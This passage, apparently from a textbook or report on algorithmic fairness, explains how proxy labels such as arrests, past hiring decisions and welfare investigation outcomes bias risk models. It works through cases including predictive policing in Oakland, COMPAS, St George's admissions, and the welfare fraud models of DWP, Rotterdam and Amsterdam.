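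Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, discuss errors that can enter along the way:

| Step | Where error enters |
|---|---|
| Police learn of the offence | Many victims don't report crimes; drug possession has no victim to report it, so it comes to light mainly where officers patrol |
| They identify a suspect | This is harder if the offender is a stranger, or if witnesses distrust the police |
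| They make an arrest | Officers have more discretion over minor offences; some places require an arrest after domestic violence |
| The arrest enters the data | Some agencies submit incomplete records; some arrests are of the wrong person |

A reoffending score predicts whether police will arrest a person at least once within, say, two years. If each offence independently has a 20% chance of leading to arrest, someone who commits one offence has a 20% chance of appearing in the data, and someone who commits ten has an 89% chance. If the chance per offence is 10%, those figures fall to 10% and 65%. An analyst therefore can't use the arrest rate per offence as the capture rate c for people, because halving the arrest rate halves the recorded share of occasional offenders but lowers the share of frequent ones by only about a quarter.

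Passing a fairness test on arrests is weak evidence of fairness on offending. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) considers what such a test can establish when group membership (G) affects the proxy, arrests (S), only through the target, offending (T), so that S ⊥ G | T. In that case, if people with the same model score have different arrest rates in different groups, their offending must differ too. Equal arrest rates don't prove equal offending, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. The condition itself fails if police treat groups differently when their members behave alike.

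### Drug arrests and drug use in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, estimated drug crime in Oakland, California, without using police data. They combined a 2011 national survey that asks people about their drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. This gave them an estimated number of drug users for each square on a grid of the city.

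Police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, as in the areas outside them. Residents of the two clusters were largely non-White and poor. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly than the arrests and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the drug records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all these groups, though slightly higher for White residents, at just over 15%, according to a column from the American Mathematical Society.

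PredPol's algorithm doesn't use race. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation, the company says this eliminates the possibility of civil rights violations seen with other systems. The Oakland result is a good reason to doubt this claim, because the locations of past records were enough to produce the disparity.

Among the objections Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, was that people don't always take drugs where they live. She replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social venues. This defence is reasonable for possession but weaker for dealing. The estimates also apply national patterns to local residents, so they would miss a neighbourhood where drug use was unusually high for its population. But such errors would have to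 be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference. A similar mismatch exists nationally. In their 2020 paper on biased labels, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which White Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, though Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

The study is much weaker evidence about PredPol's effects in practice. The company's defenders said its software didn't predict drug crime. Lum explained that she and Isaac chose drugs because an outside measurement existed. The Markup notes that Lum and Isaac did not examine predictions from a working system, and that independent reviews are rare because vendors have not released their raw data.

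### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers accept that drug arrests are a poor proxy, so they test reoffending scores on arrests for violence, where police have less discretion. In a 2021 study, Fogliato and colleagues examined whether arrests for violence are a better proxy. They used the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police agencies send the FBI details of the crimes they know about. These records often include the offender's race even if nobody was caught, because victims of violence usually see the offender. The study covered about 3.5 million incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender recorded as Black or White.

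| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Here, White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, and the difference was clear for robbery and assault. If these figures are right, arrests for those crimes understate Black offending relative to White offending. The usual account is that arrests exaggerate Black offending because police are quicker to arrest Black people.

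Most of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, police made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders. Even if every offender in Memphis had a 26% chance of arrest and everyone elsewhere in the state had a 54% chance, the statewide arrest rates would be about 40% for Black offenders and 53% for White offenders.

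Some difference remained within police agencies, usually in the same direction. In a regression that adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated odds of arrest were about 27% higher for White offenders in robberies but close to equal in assaults. Fogliato and colleagues warn against relying on any single figure of this kind, because the estimated effect of race changed size and sometimes direction when they changed the mix of crimes in the analysis. The effect tended to favour Black offenders when the victim was White, but was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black.

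They offer two possible reasons for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents may have lost trust in the police and be less willing to help. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a low arrest rate for Black offenders is not reassuring about how police treat Black communities.

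How often crimes lead to arrest varies by place and type of crime, and for a reoffending score these differences matter as much as the average racial gap. A model trained on Tennessee's arrests would tend to underestimate the risk from people in Memphis, whatever their race. It would also underestimate the risk from people who commit rape, which leads to arrest far less often than assault does. Fogliato and colleagues suggest designing scores to allow for these differences or to predict one type of crime at a time.

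Incident reports also have gaps. Agencies may leave out cases they consider unfounded, victims may describe the offender wrongly, and the data don't identify wrongful arrests. Most importantly, the reports leave out every crime the police never heard about.

### Crimes that never reach the police

In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) addressed this last gap with the National Crime Victimization Survey. Interviewers for this US survey ask a representative sample of people aged 12 or over whether anyone has committed a crime against them and whether the police found out.

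Because the survey and the police records can't be linked case by case, the researchers used 11,145 survey incidents to estimate how likely the police are to hear about a crime, given characteristics such as its type, the weapon and the relationship between victim and offender. They weighted each crime in the police records by one divided by that probability. For example, if police hear about half of all assaults of a certain kind, each recorded one counts as two.

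On average, police learned of about one in two violent offences and made an arrest in about one in five. By the formula above, they made an arrest in about 40% of the violent offences they knew about. Crimes with Black offenders were slightly more likely to become known to the police but less likely to end in arrest. After the adjustment, the racial gap in robbery arrests was smaller, and the gaps in assault arrests were close to zero once the analysis accounted for the crimes' characteristics.

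This method is the best available answer to the main limitation of the 2021 study, but it works only if crimes with the same listed characteristics are equally likely to reach the police in both datasets. The survey could also miss some of the same crimes as the police records, because a victim who is afraid to call the police may not tell an interviewer either. The true share of crimes that reach the police would then be below one in two. And the method can't correct data on drug arrests, because a victim survey doesn't cover crimes without victims.

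### How patrols reinforce the record

A biased record can become more biased if police use it to plan patrols. Lum and Isaac simulated this by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding the extra incidents to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Lum later pointed out that this result does not depend on the drug-use estimates. The effect would be weaker if the extra patrols deterred enough crime instead of finding more.

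Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a small difference between places can be enough to start such a loop. In their simplest model, one officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of all recorded incidents, and any crime the officer discovers there is added to the record. The officer discovers crime at the true rate, so the officer's behavior after arriving is unbiased.

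If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually receives all the visits, because each visit there adds slightly more to the record and makes the next visit there more likely. If patrols matched crime, the second area would receive 52% of the visits.

If the two areas have equal crime, the model's estimates for them do not converge to the same value. Each area's long-run share of visits settles at a random value that depends on the starting record. With 60 old incidents in the first area and 40 in the second, the first area's share typically ends up within about five percentage points of 60%. The original imbalance persists because the officer collects little information about the area with fewer visits.

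Real systems also use crimes that residents report, which weakens the feedback loop because these reports don't depend on where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and reports match true crime rates, the formula in the paper gives the area with 11% crime about 54% of the visits, close to the correct 52%. The extreme result therefore applies mainly to crimes that police discover themselves, such as drug offences. The starting records for these crimes can be badly unbalanced. In the Oakland data that Ensign and colleagues used, the region with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen region had 7, but estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first.

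They also propose a correction that works without changing the prediction software. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, they will discover nine times as many crimes there even if the true rates are equal. The police should therefore enter only 10% of the crimes discovered there into the model, and 90% of those discovered in the other area. The two effects cancel:

0.9 × 0.1 × crime rate = 0.1 × 0.9 × crime rate

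In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this brought the predictions close to the correct ratio on average, though they remained noisy. The correction accounts only for unequal patrol time, so the data will still be wrong if officers overlook offences in one area that they would record in another.

A person's own record can have a similar effect. Sharvit and Mandel (2026), in *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection*, study medical histories, where a known case of cancer in the family leads to more testing and so to more diagnoses, and they note the parallel with predictive policing. If true risk is the same for everyone,

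recorded risk ratio = detection rate with a record ÷ detection rate without one

Suppose 30% of people offend in a given year, whether or not they have a past arrest, and police detect half of the offences by people with a past arrest but only a quarter of those by people without one. The recorded rates are then 15% and 7.5%, so a past arrest appears to double the risk of offending when it has no effect.

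Recorded histories can be inaccurate even when police detect everyone's offences at the same rate. Suppose people who offended last year have a 40% chance of offending this year, others have a 20% chance, and police detect half of all offences. In the long run, people with a record from last year will be 1.75 times as likely to be recorded offending this year as people without one, rather than twice as likely, because the group without a record includes people whose offences last year went undetected.

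### When an extra input makes a model worse

An extra input can make a model worse when its label is a proxy, as distance from a clinic did in the opening section's diabetes example, yet developers usually include every input they have. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, works out when this happens. Its main example is whether a model that predicts arrests should use data on how heavily police patrol a person's neighbourhood.

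Suppose an offence leads to arrest 40% of the time in a heavily policed neighbourhood and 20% of the time elsewhere. If two people, one from each area, have two past arrests each, we would estimate about five past offences for the person in the heavily policed area and ten for the other. Suppose also that people average six offences wherever they live, and that each person's future number of offences will be halfway between that average and their own past number.

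| | Past arrests | Likely past offences | Expected future offences | Expected future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed area | 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Lightly policed area | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.6 |

A model that uses neighbourhood data will rank the first person as the higher risk, which is correct for arrests but wrong for offences. If the model uses only past arrests, it will give both people the same score, making it less accurate for arrests but more accurate for offences.

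The theorem makes this general. Let Z be the input in question, and compare two models that predict S as well as possible, one from X alone and the other from X and Z:

Ŝ(X) = E[S | X]  and  Ŝ(X, Z) = E[S | X, Z]

Adding Z changes the mean squared error on the target by

E[Var(S | X)] − E[Var(S | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŝ(X, Z), T | X)]

where a positive result means that the error grows. The first two terms together are the amount by which Z improves the prediction of S, which can't be negative. Adding Z therefore helps with T only if the covariance in the last term is more than half of that improvement. If the covariance is zero or negative and Z changes the predictions at all, the larger model is certain to be worse on the target.

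A simpler sign condition applies when Z enters the model as a straight-line term, so that Ŝ(X, Z) = f(X) + kZ with k not zero. The developer should leave Z out if

sign(E[Cov(T, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(S, Z | X)])

or if the covariance with T is zero. In words, an input does harm if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes with more of the proxy and less of the target, or the other way round. In the example, heavier policing goes with more future arrests but fewer future offences among people with the same number of past arrests.

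The developer can calculate the sign for S from the data, but the sign for T requires outside measurements or an assumption. The condition is also a one-way test, because an input that passes it can still do harm if its relationship with the target is weak. If the label's errors are only independent random noise, extra inputs generally do no harm.

The paper's first case study uses 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic White people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The other also knew whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, the researchers simulated it with the formula

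P(T = 1) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age ÷ 100 + past arrests ÷ 2 + ρZ)

where logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, and Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The assumed value of ρ sets how the district relates to offending among people of the same age and arrest record. For a 30-year-old with one past arrest, the chance of reoffending is 31% outside those districts. Inside them it is 14% if ρ is −1 and 55% if ρ is 1.

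The simpler model was better at identifying simulated reoffenders when ρ was negative, and the larger one was better when ρ was clearly positive. This can't establish which model is better in that county, because the researchers chose the simulated offences, but it does show developers that the choice depends on ρ. ρ can be negative even if crime is no rarer in heavily policed districts, because the same arrest record can reflect fewer offences there.

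The second case study had an outside measurement. The researchers used the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released from the health-spending study to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details and kept only current health. At every programme size examined, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

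This is useful evidence for anyone who can't change a model's label but can change its inputs. It probably makes the smaller model look somewhat better than it is, because current diagnoses are good at predicting next year's diagnoses. The paper recommends measuring the target for even a small subset of people, which may provide enough data to choose inputs even when it is too little to train a model.

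A developer can also keep the neighbourhood and model its effect on arrests. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* tests this approach on the same imaginary neighbourhoods. Its model treats offending as an unknown quantity that, along with policing, affects arrests. The model predicted offending better than either of the simpler models, and almost as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. But the researchers had given it nearly correct values for how offending relates to policing and to arrests, which a developer can't get from arrest data. When they gave it wrong values, its accuracy fell.

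The method did well on diabetes, where such values exist. Outside research estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model that used these figures to correct recorded diagnoses closely matched true rates in both groups. For crime, the researchers consider the necessary knowledge virtually impossible to obtain.

### Conclusions under different detection rates

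When nobody knows the detection rate, an analyst can repeat the calculation with a range of plausible rates and report how the conclusion changes. This is called a sensitivity analysis. Suppose that, among people with the same score, police rearrest 30% of Group 1 and 24% of Group 2 within two years. If there are no wrongful arrests, the true reoffending rate in each group is the recorded rate divided by the share of reoffenders whom police catch:

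| Share of reoffenders caught (Group 1 / Group 2) | True reoffending (Group 1 / Group 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 37.5% / 30% | Group 1 higher by 7.5 points |
| 80% / 64% | 37.5% / 37.5% | None |
| 80% / 50% | 37.5% / 48% | Group 2 higher by 10.5 points |

The conclusion changes when the capture rate in Group 2 falls below four-fifths of the rate in Group 1, because 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. If the analyst knows only that both capture rates are between 60% and 90%, the true rate could be anywhere from 7 percentage points higher in Group 2 to 23 points higher in Group 1. If good evidence also shows that Group 2's capture rate is within 10% of Group 1's, the range narrows to between 4 and 14 points higher in Group 1. Evidence about the ratio of the two capture rates is therefore more useful here than evidence about their level.

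Fogliato and colleagues applied this approach in their 2020 paper to COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, the score wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Critics replied that the score was calibrated for both groups, but they and ProPublica both treated rearrest as reoffending.

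The researchers asked what would happen if some White defendants had reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they assumed that police had caught every Black reoffender, so the hidden share represents how much more reoffending police missed among White defendants than among Black defendants. If that share was 12% of White defendants, the two groups would have reoffended equally often. Even then, the racial gaps in error rates would in most scenarios be larger than those ProPublica reported. The size of the gaps depends on whether the hidden reoffenders had high or low scores.

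Other conclusions were just as fragile. The score's AUC for White defendants was 0.69 on recorded arrests, but with 12% hidden it could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. In the worst case, with all the hidden reoffenders at one score level, 20 would be enough for COMPAS to fail a standard calibration test. When the researchers limited how many could be at any one level, the number rose only to 30.

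A small error in arrest data could also explain an apparent bias in a risk score. In data from Pennsylvania, White offenders had fewer rearrests than Black offenders with the same score, so the score seemed to overstate their risk. But the score would be calibrated if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders had reoffended without being arrested. That would mean police missed only 6.9% of the White people who reoffended. An agency that lowered White offenders' scores to match their arrests could be correcting a bias that doesn't exist.

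Both examples assume that police miss more White reoffenders. That is plausible for drug crime, but the incident data suggest the opposite for robbery and assault. An auditor should run the analysis under both assumptions unless there is evidence about the particular crimes and places.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built software that calculates such ranges for many fairness measures and types of error. The ranges for COMPAS changed when the researchers assumed false convictions instead of missed offences. The ranges became much narrower when they assumed that errors depended only on race and true reoffending, and one error rate could then be calculated exactly. The researchers warn that an unrealistic assumption can create false confidence, so they recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time.

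They also tested models on 14 standard datasets and found that small errors could make a fairness result meaningless. On the Adult dataset, a model trained to have equal error rates could still have the largest possible unfairness if 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of people were missing. Comparing how often a model selects people from each group was more robust because that comparison doesn't use outcomes. For the same reason, it doesn't measure whether the selections were correct.

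Courts also face the selective labels problem, since they have no outcomes for the defendants they detain. *Hidden Tails* (2026) handles missing outcomes by assuming a limit on how far they differ from observed ones. The analyst chooses a factor Γ (gamma) and assumes that, for people with the same inputs, the odds of the outcome in the hidden cases are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in the observed cases. Setting Γ to 1 assumes that the odds are the same in both.

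For example, suppose a court releases 600 of 1,000 otherwise similar defendants and police rearrest 20% of them, odds of 0.25. With Γ = 2, the odds for the other 400 would be between 0.125 and 0.5, so between 11% and 33% of them would have been rearrested if released. The rate for all 1,000 would be between 16% and 25%. With no assumption about the 400, it could be from 12% to 52%.

That range still describes arrests. If police catch between 60% and 90% of reoffenders, the share of the 1,000 who would reoffend is between 18% and 42%. To narrow this range, the court would need better evidence about Γ, perhaps from judges who release nearly everyone, and about how many reoffenders the police miss. More court records of the same kind would not narrow it.

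## Past decisions used as the target: hiring, admissions and welfare fraud

An arrest record reflects a police officer's decision as well as an offence. Some labels record only a decision, such as a recruiter's choice to interview someone or a caseworker's choice to refuse a benefit. Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that people who evaluate hiring models often use earlier hiring decisions instead of job success, the target T, because job success is subjective and hard to measure.

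A model trained on thousands of such decisions averages out random errors, such as those a recruiter makes on a bad morning, but keeps any preference that most recruiters share. It can therefore be more consistent than the recruiters but just as biased.

Developers often defend a model trained on past decisions by showing that it agrees with the people who made them. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 250 in each group are suitable. A panel interviews all 250 suitable people from Group 1, only 150 of those from Group 2, and nobody else. A model that copies the panel agrees with it on all 2,000 applicants, while a model that picks exactly the 500 suitable people agrees with it on 1,900, or 95%. An evaluator who prefers the model with higher agreement will therefore choose the one that misses 100 suitable people from Group 2 over the one that makes no mistakes.

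### Admissions at St George's and recruiting at Amazon

In the 1970s, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. The program was meant to identify promising medical students, and it used the grades that the school's selection panel gave to applications as a proxy for that promise. He studied how the panel chose, and by 1979 the program's scores correlated 90–95% with the panel's grades. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes what happened next.

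In December 1986 two senior lecturers told the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The commission found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants, or roughly 500 a year, so 60 missed interviews would equal about an eighth of the number it held.

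The school accepted the finding and revised its admissions procedures, according to a government answer in Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988). It also offered places to three people it had turned down. In Collier (2020), *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, one of the lecturers recalls that most of his colleagues ostracised him and told him he had lost any chance of becoming a professor.

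Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias but reflected the panel's. If so, the high correlation that seemed to support the program was a sign that it had copied the panel's prejudice along with its judgement. They also note that 12% of St George's students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at another London school. That comparison is weak evidence about fairness without the racial make-up of each school's applicants, which nobody had recorded. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form.

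Later evidence suggests that St George's panel was not unusual. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After adjusting for qualifications and some other differences, it found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% interval 1.19 to 1.74). A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names. A model trained on any of these schools' decisions would probably have learned to do the same.

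Amazon's recruiting tool is more famous, but there is much less public evidence about it. The target was success in a job, and the developers trained the tool on résumés from the company's past applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges, but did not report how many women this affected. Amazon abandoned the tool and told Reuters that its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. The case shows that a model can learn bias against women from past hiring, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much harm the tool did.

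### Refused payments as a measure of fraud

People who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance, a loan that covers their bills until the first payment arrives. Since May 2022 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests. Staff review the high-risk ones before deciding whether to pay.

The model's target is fraud, which requires intent, but Coston reports that the proxy was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has described the model in different ways. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) cites a reply in which DWP said that the model flags a high risk of "incorrectness" and does not flag claims for fraud investigation. But in its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP describes the output as the probability that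 an advance is fraudulent. DWP also says there that the label comes from the outcomes of past advances, but withholds further details of the data.

Currie and Spring examined 51 freedom of information requests about fraud-detection systems at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which answered seven in full. In 2024, DWP responded to a freedom of information request by releasing a partly redacted internal analysis that it had refused to give to other people. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

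DWP published figures the following year in a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Each figure below is a ratio to the comparison group, which is people aged 35 to 44 for the age rows and UK nationals for the last row:

| Group | Chance that the model refers the request | Chance that staff refuse payment after a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
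| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model refers people aged 55 to 65 far more often, but staff refuse them far less often after reviewing their cases. DWP accepts that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for the older groups.

Staff refuse referred requests from non-UK nationals about as often as those from UK nationals, which makes the figures for non-UK nationals look better. However, many more non-UK nationals go through a check that doesn't lead to a refusal. If the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and staff refuse 40 of them, the ratios imply 227 referrals and 88 refusals for every 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals. Staff would then check and pay 139 requests from non-UK nationals, compared with 60 from UK nationals.

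The second column has a deeper weakness. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refuse payment, so it checks a model trained on human decisions against another human decision. If staff are quicker to refuse foreign nationals, the 0.97 is too high. Staff don't see the score, and they also review a random sample of low-scoring requests without knowing which are which. The model therefore can't influence their decisions, but their own attitudes still can. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) warn in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. DWP could get stronger evidence by asking reviewers to judge a random sample of requests with nationality hidden, and to record deception separately from honest mistakes.

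The department says it has minimal concerns about discrimination. It points out that a person always makes the decision, that the median delay for people whom staff approve after a referral is one day, and that the model is about three times as effective as a random control group at finding high-risk requests. It adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a disparity doesn't mean members of a group commit more fraud.

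The IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP showed the IMA evidence that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. This rules out direct use of nationality as an explanation for the disparity, but the model could still produce the disparity through other inputs correlated with nationality, through a biased label, or because the groups differ in how often they make false claims.

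DWP promised in 2025 to retrain the model and repeat the analysis, and in July 2026 its most senior official wrote to MPs about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refusals. The department says its other controls prevented much more fraud.

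### Language and gender as inputs in Rotterdam

A model can also discriminate through its inputs, whatever label it is trained to predict. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients on their risk of fraud and investigated those with the highest scores, as *rotterdam risk score* describes. The model used the results of earlier investigations as a proxy for fraud.

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* used freedom of information laws to obtain the code, the training data and the model. They found that a person's gender and command of Dutch affected the score. Social workers' impressions also affected it, and someone who seemed shy got a worse score, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Human judgement entered this model through the inputs X as well as through the label.

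In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes conclude that the bias fell disproportionately on migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that the city could have spotted this bias by examining the model's categories before using it. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city gave up the system after the investigation.

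A model's inputs and its label need separate fixes. Removing language from the inputs of Rotterdam's model would have stopped it from penalising poor Dutch directly. But if investigators had searched migrants' files more thoroughly and so found more errors, the label would still have exaggerated migrants' risk, and the model could have learned that exaggeration from other inputs. A perfect record of fraud would have fixed the label, but two people with the same finances could still have received different scores because one spoke better Dutch.

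### Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to remove such inputs from the start. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers already made these decisions, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found a real problem.

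The model was meant to identify incorrect applications. As a proxy, it used whether city staff had judged a case "investigation-worthy" in about 3,400 past investigations, a judgement the city admitted was subjective. Its 15 inputs included assets and earlier benefits but not gender, nationality or age.

The city then tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results and published these figures for the original model:

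| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, although Dutch applicants fared worse on the third measure.

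Every measure except the first depends on the label. The figures imply that staff considered 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants worth investigating. That could reflect a real difference between the groups, or staff could have been more suspicious of non-Dutch applicants. If staff were wrong about just one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants whom both they and the model flagged, the third measure would be about 40% for both groups. The experts who re-examined the cases also worked for the city, so their findings can't rule this out.

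Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, whereas the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people and men more often. The model therefore can't simply have copied the caseworkers' initial judgements. It learned from the conclusions of investigations, which may themselves have been biased. It also learned from a very different mix of cases, since more than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people.

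The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Afterwards the shares of people wrongly flagged in the two groups were almost equal, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

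In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications for about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, and the share that found a problem barely changed. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

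Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting had equalised errors in one set of old applications, which did not guarantee the same balance in new ones. The city could no longer compare the model with its caseworkers, because the model had replaced them for the whole pilot. Sending a random half of applications to caseworkers would have made that comparison possible.

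The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry still in the city's public register, says that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better. That was a fair account of the equality results before the pilot. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had asked the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Through testing, the city found the failure and acted on it, but real applicants went through the extra investigations first.

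### Hiring tools in use in 2026

Employers now buy screening models from a small number of vendors, which allows researchers to study one model across many companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes the first large study of this kind, published by Stanford University researchers in May 2026. The study covers 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. One vendor's models labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", as a proxy for how well that person would do the job.

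The researchers used the four-fifths rule, a guideline from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. It flags a job if one group's recommendation rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-recommended group. They found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a job where their own group's rate fell below that threshold. These percentages include people the model recommended, so they don't measure how many lost a chance because of their race. The researchers also estimated that equal rates would have sent 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people to the next stage, which is a better guide to the loss.

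When the researchers pooled all the jobs, the disparity disappeared. A hypothetical vendor with two jobs shows how this can happen:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.2 |
| Finance | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Both | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 750 of 1,500 (50%) | 1.0 |

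An audit of the vendor as a whole would show perfect equality, even though Black applicants for the finance job are at a disadvantage. Readers of a vendor's audit should therefore ask for results by job.

Results by job have the opposite weakness, because rates for small groups vary more by chance. If a model recommends half of all applicants regardless of race, and 40 Asian people apply for a job, the share of them it recommends will fall below the 40% limit about 8% of the time. An auditor should report a confidence interval with each ratio and combine similar postings if the intervals are too wide.

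### Unequal selection and poor prediction

The Stanford figures are strong evidence that the models selected groups unequally. Whether the recommendations predict job performance is a separate question, and it requires data on how people did after an employer hired them. A lottery would pass the four-fifths rule in any large pool of applicants and predict nothing. A test of a skill that the job really needs could fail the rule if one group had fewer chances to learn it. The evidence from St George's goes further than a difference in rates, since the program itself lowered people's scores for their sex and inferred race, whatever their academic record. Nobody had to follow the students' careers to see the problem. (The next section covers tests for models that use race or sex less openly.)

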